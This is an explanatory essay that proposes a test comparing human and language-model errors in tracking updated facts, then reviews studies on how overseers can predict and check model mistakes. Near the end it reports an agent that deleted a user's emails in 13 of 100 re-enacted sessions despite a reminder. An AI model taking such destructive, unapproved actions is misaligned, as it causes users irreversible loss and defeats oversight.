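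| 2 | Tom is in Lima. | Tom is on the phone. |
| 3 | Mira is in Cairo. | Mira is in Cairo. |
| 4 | Tom is in Quito. | Tom is in Quito. |

The control list replaces each sentence that gives an outdated city with another sentence about the same person. Both lists have the same length, mention each name the same number of times, and place "Cairo" the same distance from the question. If participants do worse on the list with updates, length and position cannot explain the difference.

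The set size is two, four or six travellers, and each traveller has zero, one, two or four outdated cities, which gives 12 conditions. Sentences without a city fill the remaining lines. No city appears twice in a list, so every answer belongs to only one category. For the question about Mira, "Cairo" is correct, "Oslo" is outdated, "Lima" and "Quito" belong to another traveller, and "Paris" is not in the list. These are essentially the categories that Guo and colleagues use. Blank replies and refusals count separately.

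Two groups of people take the test. Before it starts, they learn that only the latest city counts, and they practise on two lists with feedback. During the test, both groups read the sentences one at a time, for two seconds each. The memory group then sees only the question, while the page group sees the question with the whole list. Everyone types the answer.

The models receive the same instructions, the two practice lists with their answers, and then the test list followed by the question. Each model takes the test twice, once answering with only a city and once writing out its reasoning. The city-only answers are most comparable with the page group's, because both the models and that group have the text in front of them. A model that had to answer from its own notes would be closer to the memory group, but its result would also depend on how well it took notes.

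### Why accuracy alone would mislead

Suppose the test produced the following results with four travellers. All the numbers are invented. The last four columns are for lists with four outdated cities per traveller.

| Group | Correct on control | Correct | Old value | Other traveller's city | Absent city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, memory | 80% | 60% | 14% | 18% | 8% |
| People, page | 99% | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
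| Model A | 99% | 60% | 38% | 1% | 1% |
| Model B | 68% | 60% | 7% | 28% | 5% |

On the lists with updates, the memory group and both models score 60%. Reporting only accuracy could make the two different models appear to share a human-like limit that neither has.

Model A is almost perfect until old values appear, and in nearly all its mistakes it gives an old value for the right traveller. The memory group makes several kinds of mistake, many of them even without updates. Model B does nearly as badly on the control as it does with updates, so updates can't be its main problem. It may be unable to link names to cities in a text of this length, or it may have misunderstood the question.

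The raw percentages of each error still need an adjustment, because a list offers more wrong cities of one kind than another. With four travellers and four outdated cities each, Mira has four old values, while the other three travellers have 15 cities between them. Someone picking wrong cities at random from the list would name another traveller's city almost four times as often as an old value. The following ratio allows for this:

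*R* = (*E*<sub>old</sub> / *N*<sub>old</sub>) / (*E*<sub>other</sub> / *N*<sub>other</sub>)

Each *E* is the percentage of answers with that kind of error, and each *N* is the number of cities that could produce it. Picking randomly among the listed cities gives an *R* of 1. The memory group's *R* is (14/4) / (18/15), or about 2.9, so people favour old values even though they name other travellers' cities more often. Model B's *R* is 0.9, close to the value for random picking. Model A's is above 140, but the exact figure is unreliable because the model so rarely names other travellers' cities.

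Researchers should also check whether Model A's outdated answers would be correct for a different task, as Hu and Lewis did. If it always gave Mira's first city, it might be answering "Where did Mira start?" If it usually gave the city just before the current one, interference would be a more plausible explanation.

### Guessing

Updates make a correct guess less likely. In the control with four travellers, the list contains only four cities, so someone who remembers the cities but not who is where has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. With four outdated cities per traveller, the list contains 20 cities and the chance drops to 5%, so accuracy would fall even if updates did not impair memory.

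If *p* is the observed accuracy and *g* the chance of a lucky guess, the share of questions to which people knew the answer is

*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

For the memory group, this gives 73% on the control and 58% with updates, so the drop shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 15. For Model B, the corrected figures are 57% and 58%, so its apparent drop of 8 points disappears.

This correction assumes that people who don't know the answer still remember every city on the list. If they remember none and guess from a large pool of cities, lucky guesses are rare in both versions, and the uncorrected drop is about right. The true drop for the memory group is probably between 15 and 20 points, and researchers should report both figures.

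### Slopes and ceilings

A slope describes how quickly accuracy falls as the number of old values or travellers rises. Comparing slopes is risky when one group is close to 100%, because the result can depend on the scale. Updates lower accuracy by 20 percentage points in the memory group, from 80% to 60%, but by only 3 in the page group, from 99% to 96%. The odds of a correct answer, however, fall more in the page group, by a factor of 4.1 (from 99:1 to 24:1), than in the memory group, by a factor of 2.7 (from 4:1 to 1.5:1).

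Neither scale is right in general, so a difference in slopes that reverses between them is poor evidence. The odds are also unstable when accuracy is near 100%. In a sample of 240 answers, two mistakes give odds of 119 to 1 and three give 79 to 1.

The test works better if it is hard enough that neither people nor models score near 100%. The page group could get only a few seconds to answer, or much longer lists, so that its accuracy falls to between 60% and 90%. A strong model might need hundreds of old values per traveller before its accuracy falls too. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* includes a similar test about people who move between cities in its ten-task benchmark, but the models were nearly perfect, which left few errors to compare.

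Once the lists differ in difficulty, researchers can compare errors at equal accuracy instead of equal load. If people reach 60% with four old values and a model reaches 60% with 64, the values of *R* at those two points are comparable, because *R* allows for the number of cities. The difference in load is a separate result about ability. To compare slopes, researchers should use a range of loads in which neither group scores near the ceiling or near chance.

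### Choosing the sample

With 120 people in each group and two questions per condition, every condition has 240 answers. An accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Each person reads 24 lists, which takes 24 minutes plus the time to answer.

Human scores depend partly on who takes the test. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people perform on visual puzzles, describes its average scores as those of a typical paid internet worker at a given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers or a broader sample could change those scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants and any important differences between the tests given to people and to the model. Memory research could adopt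 both requirements.

When testing a model, it is more important to use many different lists than to repeat runs. Ten runs on one list show how much the model's answer varies, but they aren't equivalent to testing ten people. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from a model vary little. Related models aren't independent either, since they often share training data and methods, so Hou and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families of models.

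If two people in each group receive each list, the results can show whether people and models fail on the same lists. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 60% of lists. By chance, they would both be right on 36% and both wrong on 16%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, their agreement beyond chance is (64 − 52) / (100 − 52), or a quarter of the maximum possible. To judge whether that is a lot, we can compare it with how well two people agree with each other. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for judgements on common-sense questions. Answers from one half of the human participants predicted 93% of the variation in the other half's average answers to text questions, while the best model predicted 59%.

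### Results that would count against the parallel

Researchers should decide before the test which results would count against a parallel. For errors, they might require the model's *R* to be between half and twice people's at the same accuracy, or about 1.5 to 5.8 given the memory group's *R* of 2.9. If the model's whole range of uncertainty falls outside these limits, as it probably would for Model A, the errors differ even if accuracy is the same. If the range crosses a limit, the test is inconclusive, and failing to find a difference in a small sample is not evidence of similarity.

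The page group matters most for deciding whether people and models share a cause. If a time limit lowered the group's accuracy to 60% and its *R* fell to about 1, that would suggest people favour old values only when they have to rely on memory. A model that favours old values with the whole text in its input would then need a different explanation. If the page group still favoured old values, competition between cities linked to the same name would remain a possible cause in both people and models.

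A further experiment could test whether old values compete because they share a cue. In one version, every sentence begins with a different day, as in "On Monday, Mira is in Oslo", and only her current city is paired with Thursday. In the other, every sentence begins with "On Thursday". Both versions end with the question "Where is Mira at the end of Thursday?" If the shared cue causes the competition, separate days should reduce old-value errors in both people and models. A clear reduction in people and none in a model that still had room to improve would be strong evidence against the errors having the same cause in both. A reduction in both would support only the broad claim that similar cues cause competition, since people and models could resolve that competition in different ways.

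## What overseers should expect of a model's errors

Overseers deciding whether to trust a model with a task seldom have results from a controlled test. Usually they have seen the model answer a few questions, and they guess from those how it will do on the rest.

### Predicting one answer from another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. Participants did not learn which model had answered.

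Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to change them. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

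These habits can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. People might use the first only for arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If they ask the second model the same number of questions in each subject, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first model gets none wrong.

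To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of people's estimates with the answers of eight models. The score for one question is

*y* · *b* + α · (1 − *y*) · (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the estimated chance of a right answer, and α is the weight on mistakes. A person with a given α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. After dividing by the highest score possible for each model, they obtained these results, among others:

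| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, but the gap at 99% is small. Mistakes are weighted so heavily there that the score is close to the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have put the chance of a right answer to those questions at a little over 60%. The division also gives no credit for making fewer mistakes overall, so GPT-4 could still be the safer choice. The result is better evidence that people trust many of the wrong answers models give than that weaker models are safer.

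In one case, Llama-2-70B correctly tracked three football players as they traded positions, then failed a nearly identical problem with different starting positions. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

### Difficulty for people and for models

People also tend to assume that a model finds the same things difficult as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and describe the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as

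*d* = λ · *d*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ) · *d*<sub>A</sub>

Here *d*<sub>H</sub> is the task's difficulty for people, *d*<sub>A</sub> is its actual difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. Projection makes a mistake on a task people find easy look especially bad. Judging people this way makes sense, since a pupil who can't add will probably fail at algebra too, but it can mislead when the AI's mistakes have little to do with how hard people find a task.

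Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, on 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them and failed about as often on problems that people find easy as on those they find hard. The researchers had 911 people predict ChatGPT's results and 222 predict those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates of success were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants therefore still relied too much on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's results. Their estimates for ChatGPT also fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

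In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. Human solvers did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). After 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups were small, but the result suggests that a plainer interface can help people notice where an AI is weak.

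Odd mistakes can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly good. Some of the mistakes were ones a reasonable person might make, and others were stranger. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after seeing the more reasonable ones.

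A newer experiment found less projection in what people were willing to pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that made one, three or five mistakes in ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as mistakes increased. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But mistakes on simple diagrams did more to lower participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if the pattern is easy to learn.

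What people find difficult is sometimes a reasonable guide to where a model will err. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models often fail on the same slightly altered everyday problems. An overseer shouldn't assume that people find a question easy just because it looks easy.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, written in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires the model to bind colours to positions.

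The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and in every group they got at least one answer right in four tries. When every answer had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time on independent attempts gets four in a row right only 89% of the time, and 20 in a row 54% of the time. The test also overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because each group was built from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text.

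A single success is weak evidence that a model is reliable, even on an easy task. It can be weaker still when the task involves a long list of updates. When Chattaraj and Raj gave each category at least 200 values, accuracy on the latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the random sequence, so one trial could make a model look reliable or useless.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that a system with a good average score can still fail on the tasks an organisation uses most. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses instead. For long sessions, that profile would need to cover how well the model tracks updates and keeps similar items apart.

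### A confident answer is a checked answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read models' explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people gave the right one the higher estimate only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

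Explanations can still help people predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. People predicted more accurately when they could also read GPT-4's explanation, though how much this helped depended strongly on how the two questions differed. Participants predicted what the model would say, not whether it was right, so the result doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes.

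Advice can also suppress people's own doubts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered six hard questions about films, with or without a model that usually got them wrong. With the model available, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. The researchers chose a model that would fail, so these figures show how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often they receive it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer.

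Asking a model how sure it is has had mixed results as a check for errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews several measures of a model's confidence and finds that they typically rank a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of the right answers. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of experiments, the models' stated confidence, unlike people's, did not track their accuracy.

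A better check is to ask the same question several times in separate sessions and see whether the answers agree in meaning. In tests, a version of this called semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its value as a routine check on context failures is an inference. Repeated questioning can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time, and old-value errors can follow a consistent pattern, so for an important fact the overseer should also find the line in the source that supports the answer.

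Developers can also have a model use wording that matches its internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched. They estimated this by selecting the cases in which it happened to match. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

### Perfect recall means reliable tracking

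A model that can repeat a long list may still lose track of which entries are current. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, o1 ranked first of 39 models at recalling the first value in each category and 35th at recalling the latest. Missing answers may partly explain the low rank, but the two abilities were only weakly related across all the models.

Before a model acts on information that can change, an overseer can ask it to state the current value and identify the entry it came from. For example, an agent about to ship an order could give the delivery address and the message in which the customer supplied it. This recommendation is an inference. The check works only if someone compares the reply with the record, because the model may repeat an outdated address.

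Overseers can instead give the model the current state directly, which eliminated the errors in the tests with warehouse and software-release logs. Where ordinary software can track that state, the model doesn't need to reconstruct it.

### The latest correction wins

Correcting a value often works with strong models when there is one clear correction and one question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, made no errors in Guo and colleagues' long conversations. Corrections are less reliable when the model is weaker, when it has to report many values at once, or when someone mentions the old value again.

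The overseer can restate the current value just before the question. Guo and colleagues found that such reminders corrected many errors, though some models still gave an old value. Asking for one or two values at a time should also help, since Llama 4 Maverick did far better when reporting two categories than when reporting 46. However, that experiment did not test splitting a long request into several short ones.

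The wording of a correction may matter too. "The meeting is at four" leaves only the new time near the question, while "The meeting is no longer at three, it's at four" repeats the old one. In experiments, repeating an old value made models more likely to return to it, which suggests that the first wording is better.

### A wrong answer means lost information

Often the information is still there, as the linear probes showed for old-value errors. After compaction, however, the information may really be gone.

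A model can also distort earlier information rather than lose it. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a user who had postponed a decision to unify something, which the model turned into an instruction never to unify it. Someone who saw only the model's later replies might think it had forgotten the plan, when it had replaced the plan with its opposite. The transcript still showed what the user had said. When the researchers gave the exchange to other models to analyse, Claude Sonnet identified the reversal in four of five sessions, so a second model may help catch such errors.

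To diagnose a wrong answer, an overseer should first look for the fact the answer depends on in the exact text the model received. If the fact is missing or altered, the likely cause is the summary or the surrounding software. If it is present, the overseer can open a new session and supply only the relevant lines. If the model then answers correctly, that suggests other material in the original session interfered. If it is wrong again, that suggests it can't do the task or has misunderstood the question. This procedure follows the logic of control conditions in memory experiments, but its use by overseers is untested.

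### Repeating an instruction fixes the problem

Repeating instructions works well for some failures and poorly for others. In Wang and colleagues' compaction tests, adding a dropped rule back at the end of the summary restored almost full compliance. But in their re-enactment of the email-deletion incident, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after a reminder, which is far too many for an action that a user can't easily undo. Wang and Sun's instruction to forget earlier updates helped only a little.

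An overseer should therefore repeat a rule after each compaction. Researchers have tested this, but the reminder doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. The software can also block deletions, payments and messages to other people until a person approves them. The case for blocking is an inference, but a strong one, because a block outside the model works even if the model has lost the rule or fails to apply it.

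### Longer texts are always riskier

Length does some harm, but competition between similar items often does more. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, handled Guo and colleagues' longer texts well unless they contained old values. The mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* came from single questions, so short inputs can lead to errors too.

A large context window is also a poor sign that a model will recall information accurately. Window size explained less than 1% of the variation in how well Chattaraj and Raj's models recalled first values, and Wang and Sun found that it had no effect on recall of the latest values.

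Before relying on an answer from a long text, an overseer can look for anything the model might confuse with the right information, such as earlier drafts, replaced prices or two customers with similar names. Removing outdated versions should help more than cutting the same amount of unrelated text. Experiments have tested the effect of the number of old values, but the advice to find and remove them is an inference. If the overseer asks a model to shorten the text instead, its summary may drop a rule that still applies.
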